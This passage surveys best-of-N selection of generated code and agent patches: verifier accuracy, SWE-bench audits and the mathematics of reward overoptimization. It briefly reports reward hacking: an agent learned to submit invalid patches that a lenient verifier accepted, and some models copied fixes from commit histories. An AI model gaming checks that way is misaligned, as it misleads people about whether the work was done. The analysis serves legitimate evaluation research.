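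| Generator as judge | 76.1% | 56.9% | 6% / 3% |
| Consensus by code similarity | 76.8% | 57.4% | 12% / 6% |
| Consensus by embeddings | 77.6% | 58.7% | 19% / 16% |
| CodeT | 79.3% | 61.1% | 32% / 33% |
| SRank | 79.8% | 61.3% | 37% / 34% |
| SEP | 82.6% | 64.7% | 60% / 59% |
| Oracle pass@10 | 87.3% | 70.4% | 100% / 100% |

CodeT recovered roughly twice as much of the headroom as the best text-only selector in the table, which uses embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for programs with similar meanings. The order sometimes changed for individual generators, and the embedding method beat CodeT in 3 of 14 comparisons. SEP's lead may come partly from filtering programs with the visible tests, while CodeT and SRank rely on generated tests.

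Neither study tested mean log-probability or a reward model trained specifically on code. Selection by execution isn't always the best method. On HumanEval, it did worse than perplexity in Mächtle and colleagues' decompilation experiments, and worse than coder-reviewer scoring when each task had only one test input.

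## Choosing among patches written by software agents

A software agent that fixes a GitHub issue searches the repository, edits files and runs code over dozens of turns, then submits a patch, which is a list of changed lines. Every extra candidate requires another complete run, usually inside a container that holds the project and its dependencies. Brown and colleagues made 250 attempts per issue to measure coverage on SWE-bench Lite, but studies that select among agents' runs usually draw between 8 and 32. Evaluating runs before they finish can save some computation, though most selectors evaluate only finished patches.

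A verifier can read only the patch or the full record of the agent's work, which may show that the agent ignored an error message or never reproduced the bug. It can also run model-written tests, or predict test results without running anything.

The usual benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 issues from 12 open-source Python repositories. Each issue has hidden tests, some of which fail on the original code and some of which already pass. A patch counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

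### SWE-RM reads the whole run

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a verifier that reads the agent's full run and the final patch, then answers YES or NO to whether the agent resolved the issue. If the two answers have log-probabilities $l_{\text{yes}}$ and $l_{\text{no}}$, the score is

$$r = \frac{e^{l_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{l_{\text{yes}}} + e^{l_{\text{no}}}}.$$

The model has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. It can take in 256,000 tokens at once. For training data, the team collected more than 400,000 runs by two Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept about 100,000 of them, from roughly 170 repositories. The team labeled each run by its test results. They dropped issues that no run had solved, since their tests were often unfair, and settled on two successful runs for every failed one.

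The table shows accuracy on SWE-bench Verified when each verifier chose from 32 runs per issue. Agentless and one part of the DeepSWE system execute tests that a model wrote. Like SWE-RM, the SWE-Gym verifier and the other part of DeepSWE read the run.

| Selector | Method | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (single run) | n/a | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless | Runs tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
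| SWE-Gym | Reads the run | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE, tests | Runs tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSWE, reader | Reads the run | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | Reads the run | 62.0% | 74.6% |

SWE-RM raised the weaker generator's score by 10.4 points and the stronger one's by 7.6. With three of the four earlier verifiers, selecting from 32 runs per issue gave slightly worse results than a single run of Qwen3-Coder-Max. The largest of those losses was ten issues out of 500, so some of this may be noise, but the extra runs took a lot of computation and brought no improvement.

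Much of SWE-RM's advantage seems to come from being able to read long runs. When Shum and colleagues limited the verifier to 32,000 tokens, only 12.5 percent of runs fit, and the patches it selected were correct 67.4 percent of the time. At 64,000 tokens, 88.3 percent of runs fit and accuracy was 70.6 percent. At 256,000, every run fit and accuracy reached 74.4 percent. The verifier can't score a run that doesn't fit, so it can't select that run's patch even if the patch is correct. The SWE-Gym verifier has a 32,000-token limit, which may explain most of its poor result. DeepSWE's verifier can read 76,000 tokens, enough for most of these runs, so it must have had other problems.

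Too little training data may be one reason a verifier selects worse patches as the number of candidates grows. The SWE-Gym verifier was trained on 2,636 runs, and the one that DeepSWE's reader builds on was trained on 3,321. In Shum and colleagues' experiments, verifiers trained on more than 20,000 runs generally selected better patches as candidates were added, while some trained on fewer than 5,000 selected worse ones. The team's explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a run unlike anything in the training data, and one wrong patch with a very high score is enough to make the verifier choose wrongly.

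Shum and colleagues compared training settings on the same 500 issues they used for the final results, which probably inflates SWE-RM's results a little. The effect should be small compared with the reported gains, because varying the ratio of successful to failed runs changed accuracy by at most 2.4 points.

### Two verifiers with the same gain

Shum and colleagues also argue that the gain from best-of-N selection is not enough to judge a verifier. They trained two verifiers, A and B, on 20,000 runs each. Selecting with A improved accuracy by 4.7 points, and selecting with B improved it by 4.5. But when the team used the verifiers as rewards in reinforcement learning, the agent trained with A improved steadily, while training with B became unstable and collapsed. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third of B's.

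Selection uses only the identity of the top-scoring run, whereas reinforcement learning uses every score. Suppose a verifier gives two correct runs scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and two wrong runs 0.8 each. Selection returns a correct patch. Training, however, rewards each wrong run four times as strongly as the second correct one. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update to the agent is

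$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi(\tau)\bigr],$$

where τ is a run, r(τ) its score and π(τ) the probability that the agent produces it.

A verifier's scores have to separate good runs from bad ones as well as be calibrated. A verifier that gives every run the average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but the agent would learn nothing from it, because the average of $\nabla \log \pi(\tau)$ is zero. An appendix to the paper is therefore wrong to claim that a perfectly calibrated verifier gives the same average update as the true results would. This is a reason to measure AUC as well as calibration. The experiment can't show which of the two properties mattered more, because A and B also learned from different mixtures of agents and issues.

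AUC still cannot substitute for selected accuracy. On Qwen3-Coder-Flash's runs, the SWE-Gym verifier and SWE-RM had nearly equal AUCs, 0.776 and 0.783, but their selected accuracies were 51.2 and 62.0 percent. Shum and colleagues computed AUC over all 16,000 runs together, so it partly reflects which issues were easy, as do the AUC figures for perplexity.

### SWE-World predicts the test results

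Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-World*, trained a language model to predict test results, so that developers can train agents without building a container for every project. Given a patch, the model reasons about what the tests would do, writes a test report and ends with a verdict of 1 or 0. To choose among eight candidate patches, the system collects three verdicts on each and returns the patch with the highest average.

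Accuracy on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55.0 percent with one candidate to 68.2 percent with eight. On the same candidates, an earlier verifier from R2E-Gym reached 59.4 percent and levelled off at around five candidates. One from OpenHands reached 59.6 percent, but its accuracy fluctuated from about three candidates onwards. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning about the tests instead of reading a score off a single YES or NO token.

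A much simpler explanation is that the prompt for their model includes the hidden tests and the reference patch (the fix that the project's developers wrote), while the two earlier verifiers had neither. The prompt also instructs the model to compare the candidate with the reference patch. By the usual definition, SWE-World's model isn't a verifier, because it sees the tests that decide whether a patch is correct. Nobody has a reference patch for an issue that is still open, so the 13.2-point gain is a poor guide to what a developer could expect. Sun and colleagues also ran this comparison themselves, and an independent one would need to give all three models the same information.

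Even when the model had the reference patch and the tests, its verdict matched the real test result for only 75.4 percent of runs. Asking it three times may not have helped much, because the paper gives the sampling temperature as 0, at which the three verdicts should be nearly identical. Since each verdict was 1 or 0, many candidates would then have tied.

The model's errors mattered more in training. When Sun and colleagues used a version that judged patches without reasoning first, the agent's runs became much shorter after about 20 training steps. The agent had learned to submit short, invalid patches that the model accepted.

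Selection also helped several other agents. *Skywork-SWE* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a rise from 38.0 to 47.0 percent, using eight candidates according to a table in SWE-World. In the same table, DeepSWE rose from 42.2 to 59.0 percent and SWE-Lego from 52.6 to 58.8, each with 16 candidates. DeepSWE's gain came from combining its two verifiers on its own agent's runs. On Qwen3-Coder-Max's runs, each of those verifiers used alone changed accuracy by less than a point, so a large gain with one agent is weak evidence of a similar gain with another.

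### SWE-RL draws up to 500 patches

Large pools of patches are more practical when each patch doesn't need a long agent run. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed sequence of steps. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model picks the files that probably need changing, then reads them in full and writes an edit. The model also writes reproduction tests, which are meant to show whether the bug is still there. The system runs these tests on the patches and submits the highest-ranked one.

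| Patches per issue | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| 20 | 33.6% |
| 160 | 40.0% |
| 500 | 41.0% |

Increasing the number of patches per issue from 20 to 160 solved 32 more issues out of 500. Increasing it from 160 to 500 solved only five more and required an extra 170,000 patches across the benchmark. With 500 patches per issue, accuracy rose from 38.8 to 41.0 percent as the number of reproduction tests grew to 20, and another ten tests did not raise it further.

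Accuracy had nearly levelled off by 160 patches, but these figures don't show why. The selector may have missed correct patches, or the extra patches may have solved few new issues. Oracle accuracy at 160 and 500 patches would distinguish between these explanations. Results are also limited by whether the system chooses the right files, since every patch for an issue depends on that choice. Wei and colleagues list the large number of samples as a limitation, since running so many patches may be impractical for projects whose tests take a lot of computation.

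### What the audits found in the hidden tests

All of these results depend on SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 issues, chosen because the o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each issue. They found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4 percent).

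The most common fault, found in 35.5 percent of the audited issues, was a test that only a particular implementation can pass. One issue is a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working patch fails if it gives the function another name. In another 18.8 percent, the tests check for behaviour that the description leaves out. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

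Those 82 issues are 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If no patch could pass their tests, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, and Qwen3-Coder-Max with SWE-RM would be 9 points below the maximum instead of 25. But some models pass such tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 issues that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a parameter called `edit_only` from a later version of the software. The tests required this parameter, but the description didn't clearly specify it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce original fixes or details of the descriptions for some issues. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels "Flawed".

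OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. The best pass rate had already reached 80.3 percent, so if 30 percent of tasks are broken, models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

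Some tasks are broken because they are too easy to pass. The engineers identified weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent review put the figure at 4.1 percent. The true share could be higher because neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter hadn't flagged. The audit of SWE-bench Verified doesn't provide a comparable figure because it covered only issues that o3 often failed.

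### How faulty tests distort selection results

How a faulty benchmark issue affects selection results depends on the fault. If no patch can pass an issue's tests, including that issue lowers the single-run score, selected accuracy and the oracle score by the same proportion. The selector's gain in points shrinks, but it still closes the same share of the gap between the single-run and oracle scores.

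Tests that require a name that the issue doesn't state can inflate the oracle figure, as CodeContests tests do when they accept only one of several correct outputs. If every patch for an issue is correct but only 2 percent use the expected name, a pool of 32 patches has a 48 percent chance of containing one that passes, and a selector has no basis for choosing it over the others.

Weak tests can make a bad selector look as good as a perfect one. Suppose an issue has ten candidate patches, of which two are complete fixes, four are incomplete but pass the tests, and four fail. Random choice has a measured accuracy of 60 percent, but a true accuracy of 20 percent. A selector that always picks a complete fix and one that always picks an incomplete patch that passes would both score 100 percent, an apparent gain of 40 points over random choice. In true accuracy, the first gains 80 points and the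 second loses 20.

Learned verifiers may be especially prone to this because their training labels come from similar tests. SWE-RM's training data excluded issues that no run had solved, which should remove those with the strictest tests but not those with weak tests. If a verifier's base model was trained on the original fixes, the verifier might also recognize patches that resemble them without being able to judge patches for a new project. OpenAI's audit makes this plausible, but it tested models that write patches, not verifiers.

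Agents can also find the answer during the run. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Sun and colleagues blocked the commands that reveal these histories. A verifier given only the patch would rate a copied solution as a good fix, while one given the whole run could detect the copying.

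### Whether maintainers would accept the patch

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, care about more than tests. They may reject a patch that passes because it is hard to read, changes unrelated code or solves the problem in the wrong place, and they may accept one that fails only because it uses a different function name from the one the tests expect. OpenAI notes that the tests in these benchmarks come from changes that developers often discussed at length, and that many of them check for one specific change rather than for any valid solution.

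Shum, Sun, Wei and their colleagues all measure selection by hidden tests, and none reports asking maintainers about the selected patches. Their gains therefore don't show how many more patches a project would merge. A direct test would be to show maintainers the selected patch and a random one from the same pool, without saying which is which, and ask whether they would merge each. The random patch provides a baseline, since selection might raise the share of patches that pass the tests without changing the share that maintainers would merge.

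## Why a larger N can help, stall or hurt

The effects of drawing more candidates have varied widely across experiments. Ma and colleagues' trained verifier chose better programs from 64 candidates than from 8. SWE-RL gained little beyond 160 patches per issue. On MBPP, ranking by mean log-probability got worse as the number of candidates grew.

When selected accuracy plateaus, extra samples waste computation but don't lower it. In overoptimization, selected accuracy falls even though the score of the selected program keeps rising. Selected accuracy can plateau below the oracle if the verifier accepts some wrong programs, but it falls only if wrong programs are especially common among the very highest scores.

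### The ceiling for a verifier that accepts or rejects

Suppose each candidate for a task is correct with probability p. The verifier accepts a wrong program with probability a, the false-positive rate, and rejects a correct one with probability b, the false-negative rate. The system returns one of the accepted programs at random, and it fails if the verifier accepts none.

A single candidate is both correct and accepted with probability p(1 − b), and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)a. The verifier therefore accepts a candidate with probability

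$$s = p(1-b) + (1-p)a.$$

Among accepted programs, the share that are correct is p(1 − b)/s. This share doesn't depend on N, because a larger pool adds correct and wrong accepted programs in the same proportion. N affects only the chance that the verifier accepts at least one program, so selected accuracy is

$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)a}\,\bigl[1-(1-s)^N\bigr].$$

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula and extends it to pools from several generators. The bracket approaches 1 as N grows, so accuracy approaches a ceiling equal to the fraction in front of the bracket. With a = b = 0.1, the results are as follows.

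| Candidates | p = 0.2: selected / oracle | p = 0.01: selected / oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% / 20% | 0.9% / 1% |
| 10 | 66% / 89% | 5.7% / 10% |
| 100 | 69% / 100% | 8.3% / 63% |
| Limit | 69% / 100% | 8.3% / 100% |

Both columns use the same verifier. Its approval multiplies the odds that a program is correct by (1 − b)/a, which is 9 here. Odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, a 69 percent chance that the program is correct, while odds of 1 to 99 become only 9 to 99, or about 8 percent. A verifier that works well on easy tasks can therefore be nearly useless on hard ones, where a large N matters most.

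False positives lower the ceiling more than false negatives do. On the harder task, eliminating false negatives would raise the ceiling only from 8.3 to 9.2 percent, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01 would raise it to 48 percent. Agrawal and colleagues prove that with no false positives, the ceiling is 100 percent as long as the verifier accepts some correct programs. False negatives then only increase the number of samples needed.

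An imperfect verifier can look almost perfect when N is small. Iyengar shows that false positives reduce accuracy by at most N times the average false-positive rate. If that rate is 1 in 10,000, a pool of 100 loses at most one percentage point. The limit grows with N, so a good result with 100 candidates is weak evidence that the verifier will work well with 10,000.

Tasks in a benchmark have different ceilings and reach them at different speeds. Iyengar proves that the average across tasks levels off exponentially fast if the false-positive rate stays above some fixed minimum on every task. If that rate is close to zero on some tasks, the average can keep rising slowly for much longer. The average may therefore still be rising long after many of the tasks have stopped improving.

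Asking the verifier several times can raise the ceiling if it doesn't make the same mistake each time. If its errors were independent, a majority of three verdicts would reduce both error rates from 0.1 to 0.028 and raise the ceiling on the harder task to 26 percent. But Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Extra verdicts lower the ceiling if they increase the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. This happened on MATH-500 but not on the science questions in GPQA.

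Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make the same argument for code checked by unit tests with limited coverage in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Sampling programs until one passes can't reduce the probability that a wrong program passes, so it can't remove the ceiling. They also found that the best number of attempts was often below 10 once they counted the harm from wrong programs that pass.

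That result is consistent with the formula, in which accuracy never falls as N grows. With more samples, the system also returns more wrong programs, particularly on hard tasks where it would otherwise have returned nothing. A user who prefers no answer to a wrong one may therefore want a smaller N even while accuracy is still rising.

### Selecting the highest score

With a continuous score, the result depends on how often the highest-scoring programs are correct. Let u be a program's score quantile, so a program at u = 0.98 scores higher than 98 percent of the programs the generator writes for the task. Let Q(u) be the chance that a program at quantile u is correct.

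As in the earlier formula for a fixed ranking, a program wins only if the other N − 1 score lower, which here happens with probability $u^{N-1}$. Any of the N programs could be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density $Nu^{N-1}$. Averaging the chance of correctness over the winner's possible quantiles gives selected accuracy:

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Whether or Where?* to work out when selection gets worse as N grows. Every quantile of the scores counts equally with one sample, but with 100 samples the selected program comes from the top 2 percent of scores 87 percent of the time.

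Take an invented verifier for which 30 percent of programs are correct below the median score, 60 percent between the median and the 98th percentile, and only 20 percent above that. The integral splits into three parts:

$$V(N) = 0.3(0.5^N) + 0.6(0.98^N - 0.5^N) + 0.2(1-0.98^N).$$

| Candidates | Selected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44.2% |
| 2 | 50.9% |
| 5 | 55.2% |
| 10 | 52.7% |
| 25 | 44.1% |
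| 100 | 25.3% |

The first few extra samples help because they make the selected program unlikely to come from the bottom half. Later samples mostly increase the chance that it comes from the bad top 2 percent. From 25 samples onwards, selection is worse than choosing at random, and accuracy eventually approaches 20 percent.

The peak comes early because the benefit of another sample shrinks much faster than the harm. Going from N samples to N + 1 changes accuracy by

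$$0.3(0.5^{N+1}) - 0.4(0.02)(0.98^N).$$

The benefit halves with each added sample, but the harm shrinks by only 2 percent. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that selected accuracy can fall only if Q falls somewhere. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(N) also has at most one peak, so once an extra sample stops helping, later ones won't help either.

Ranking accuracy barely reflects this defect. In the example, it is 0.64 and would rise only to 0.65 if the top 2 percent were as good as the programs just below them. The same change would raise accuracy with 100 samples from 25 to 60 percent.

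The same reward model can produce a plateau under one selection rule and overoptimization under another. Suppose the system used the same scores but accepted every program above the median and returned one of those at random. Since 58.4 percent of the accepted programs are correct, accuracy would rise to about 58 percent as N grows and stay there. Choosing the top score is still better when correctness keeps rising with the score, because the top programs are then more likely to be correct than the average accepted one.

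### Four conditions for a decline

For a larger N to reduce accuracy, four things have to be true together:

1. The selector chooses programs with the highest scores.
2. Some wrong programs receive those scores.
3. Wrong programs are common enough among the top scores to outweigh the correct ones there.
4. N is large enough for the pool to contain such programs.

A verifier with many false positives may satisfy only the second condition. If its errors are spread evenly over the programs it rates highly, accuracy levels off but doesn't fall. Soft and pessimistic selection rules weaken the first condition by relying less on the highest scores.

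How many wrong programs it takes to "outweigh" the correct ones depends on whether selection is compared with its accuracy at a smaller N or with random choice. If selection has reached 90 percent accuracy but only 70 percent of the top-scoring programs are correct, accuracy will fall as N grows, even though most of those programs are correct. Selection does worse than random choice only if the share of correct programs is lower at the top than in the generator's whole output. On a task where 1 percent of all programs are correct, choosing from a top group with 5 percent correct is still five times as accurate as choosing at random.

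The fourth condition makes declines hard to rule out, because accuracy can rise all the way to the largest N tested and still fall at a larger N. Gui and colleagues show that a defect in the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until N is near 1/δ. For example, a defect in the top 1 in 10,000 scores can change accuracy by at most one percentage point with 100 samples, but about 63 percent of pools of 10,000 samples contain a program from that top fraction. Gui and colleagues also found declines on MBPP+, so the conditions do sometimes hold for real programs.

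### How often the verifier makes very large errors

Whether wrong programs dominate the highest scores depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose a perfect verifier would give a correct program a score of 1 and a wrong one 0, but the actual verifier adds a random error. A program with score s is then either correct with an error of s − 1, or wrong with an error of s. If the errors have density f and don't depend on whether the program is correct, Bayes' rule gives

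$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid s)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid s)} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{f(s-1)}{f(s)}.$$

The table shows the chance that a program is correct when p = 0.2, for three error distributions, each with a scale of 1.

| Score | Normal | Laplace | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 40% | 31% |
| 2 | 53% | 40% | 43% |
| 5 | 96% | 40% | 35% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 40% | 27% |

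Normal errors have light tails, so very large errors are extremely rare. An error of 5 is about 90 times as rare as an error of 4, so a score of 5 is strong evidence that the program is correct. Accuracy keeps improving with N, but slowly, because higher scores are increasingly rare.

With Laplace errors, positive errors become 2.7 times rarer with each additional unit of size, however large they already are. Scores above 1 therefore all provide the same evidence, and accuracy levels off as N grows.

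The t distribution has heavy tails. An error of 10 is about two thirds as common as an error of 9, so a score of 10 does little to distinguish a correct program from a wrong one. As N grows, accuracy rises and then falls back towards 20 percent, the rate for random choice. Gui and colleagues calculate that with these errors and half of all programs correct, the best N is 11. With five degrees of freedom, which makes the tails lighter, the best N is between 22 and 24. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changed the best N, though it would lower the accuracy reached there.

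Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had already proved a related result about keeping only answers whose score exceeds a threshold. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the score's errors are independent of true quality and have much heavier tails than quality does, raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality of the remaining answers back to that of unselected ones. If the errors have sufficiently light tails, average quality instead rises without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound. Correctness has an upper bound, so for code, accuracy approaches 100 percent with light-tailed errors.

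Kwa and colleagues examined two general-purpose reward models for language to see which case applies in practice. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 answers written by a Llama model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails. Its scores for 30,000 random token strings were harder to interpret.

This is only mildly reassuring for code, because the team measured the distribution of scores rather than errors, and a sample of 16,000 can miss rare failures. Gui and colleagues prove that if even a tiny share of a verifier's errors come from a heavy-tailed distribution, accuracy eventually falls back to that of choosing at random as N grows.

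The assumption that errors are independent of correctness is also doubtful, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. Wrong programs may well receive more variable scores than correct ones, since some crash and others look almost perfect. Suppose correct programs' scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong programs' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A score of 2 then multiplies the odds that a program is correct by about 2.2, but a score of 5 divides them by almost 8. With a large enough N, the selector would nearly always return a wrong program, even though both distributions are normal.

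Independent heavy-tailed errors only reduce selection to the level of random choice, but unequal variability can make it worse than random. Gui and colleagues simulated six cases in which lower-quality answers had more variable scores, with up to 512 candidates. Quality declined clearly in four of them, and in at least one it fell below random choice. Ranking accuracy was as high as 0.83 in a case that failed. The simulations follow the theory's assumptions, so they check the calculations but don't show how often real verifiers behave this way. Finding out requires comparing how many correct and wrong programs receive the top scores.

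### Measuring overoptimization with a gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the best-known measurements of such a decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general language instructions. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A proxy then picked the answer it scored highest out of N, and the gold model scored that answer.

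As N grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. To describe the curve, the team measured how far selection had moved the distribution of returned answers away from the generator's own. For best-of-N selection, this distance, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

$$\text{KL}_N = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

using the natural logarithm. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}_N}$, the gain in gold score over a single sample closely followed

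$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The constant α sets how fast the gain rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends downwards. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance.

A decline can be very gradual because the distance depends on the logarithm of N. The distance is 3.6 for 100 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. If the gain peaked at 100 samples, then under the formula 56 percent of the peak gain would remain at 60,000, and the gain wouldn't disappear until about 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to N = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted to all the results afterwards.

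Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell less steeply. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues compared generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same proxy. The larger one wrote better answers to begin with and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This suggests that a stronger generator doesn't necessarily make a verifier's mistakes easier to find at a given N. The result held with a second, much larger proxy, but two generator sizes are too few to establish a trend.

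Independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because they reduce the gain from selection without ever reversing it. Gao and colleagues think a large N hurt mostly because the proxy then selected answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in training, a proxy might keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it from other kinds of error.

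The formula also can't apply unchanged to the share of programs that are correct, because it predicts an unlimited loss at very large distances and accuracy can't fall below zero.

### How the best result depends on training data

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of training data changed the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias studied this question again with larger models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026). Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had each proxy select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

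For each proxy, the team found the N that gave the highest average gold score. The gain at that peak rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4.

For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 99.0 percent for $\log M$ and 80.3 percent for $\sqrt{M}$. These results are therefore much stronger evidence against growth as fast as $\sqrt{M}$ than for either slower curve over the other. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit significantly better than $\log M$.

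Aouad and colleagues also derived this pattern from a simplified model in which true quality follows a normal distribution. In that model, the greatest possible gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)},$$

where K is the largest distance that selection may move the answers from the generator's distribution. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further brings little or no extra gain, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better answers. Since the distance grows with log N, the useful number of samples should grow roughly as a power of the number of comparisons. The actual gold scores weren't exactly normal, but the curve still fitted well.

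Both experiments measure preference rewards, not program correctness. About a third of the prompts in the 2026 study involved coding, but the gold model rated those answers without running them against hidden tests. It could score a clearly explained version of `longest` that crashes on an empty list higher than a terse version that works. The gold score can therefore rise or fall without a matching change in how many of the selected programs are correct.

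## Evidence that selection finds the verifier's errors in code

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reported the first well-known decline of this kind, on GSM8K, its new set of 8,500 grade-school math problems. The researchers sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a generator and trained a 6-billion-parameter verifier to predict which ones reached the right answer. On new problems, accuracy rose as the number of solutions the verifier chose from grew to 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

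Too little training data is an unlikely cause, because 7,500 training problems with 100 solutions each give about 750,000 examples. But the labels were imperfect, because a solution with faulty reasoning counted as correct if it ended with the right number. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They took this as a sign that verifiers may rely on fairly coarse features of a solution, which a wrong solution can share.

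The reversal doesn't always appear. Gui and colleagues tested four newer reward models on the same kind of problems and found no clear decline, although their pools held at most 256 answers and the earlier verifier peaked at 400. Whether accuracy falls as samples are added depends on the verifier. By the quantile formula, accuracy can't fall if higher-scoring programs are always at least as likely to be correct. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a rise followed by a decline as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, which is too strong as a general rule for best-of-N selection.

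### Thirteen reward models and one programming benchmark

Gui and colleagues also ran the broadest test of this question that includes code. They used PPE, a public collection with 32 answers to each of about 510 prompts per task. The five tasks were MATH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects), IFEval (following precise instructions) and MBPP+. The answers came from Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Thirteen learned reward models scored the answers, giving 65 combinations of reward model and task.

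For each combination, the team compared the four highest-scoring answers in a pool of 32 with the whole pool. In six combinations, all on MBPP+, the top four were correct less often than the average answer.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Top four compared with all 32 (points) | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
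| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Eurus-RM-7B was the only one with a statistically clear rise and fall. Its accuracy was highest with two candidates and fell 5.9 points by 32 (95 percent interval 1.8 to 10.0). The initial rise was small, however. A choice between two candidates matters only when exactly one is correct, which happens for at most about half of pairs, and Eurus scored the correct program higher in just 53.7 percent of those pairs. Its accuracy at N = 2 can therefore hardly have been more than 2 points above random choice, and at N = 32 it was below random choice.

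Selecting with Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B or Nemotron-340B made results worse from the second candidate onwards. With two candidates, choosing the one that Starling scored lower would have worked better. The results for InternLM2-1.8B and Skywork-Llama were less certain. A held-out test of whether a smaller N would help was not significant for either model after correction for multiple comparisons.

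An ordinary check of ranking accuracy on MBPP+ would probably have been enough to reject these verifiers. Four of the six reward models ranked programs worse than chance, and the other two were only slightly better than chance. Across the 65 combinations, low ranking accuracy predicted where a smaller N would help about as well as the comparison of top scores did (AUCs of 0.972 and 0.983, respectively). These failures are therefore not cases where a verifier has good ranking accuracy and fails only in a large pool.

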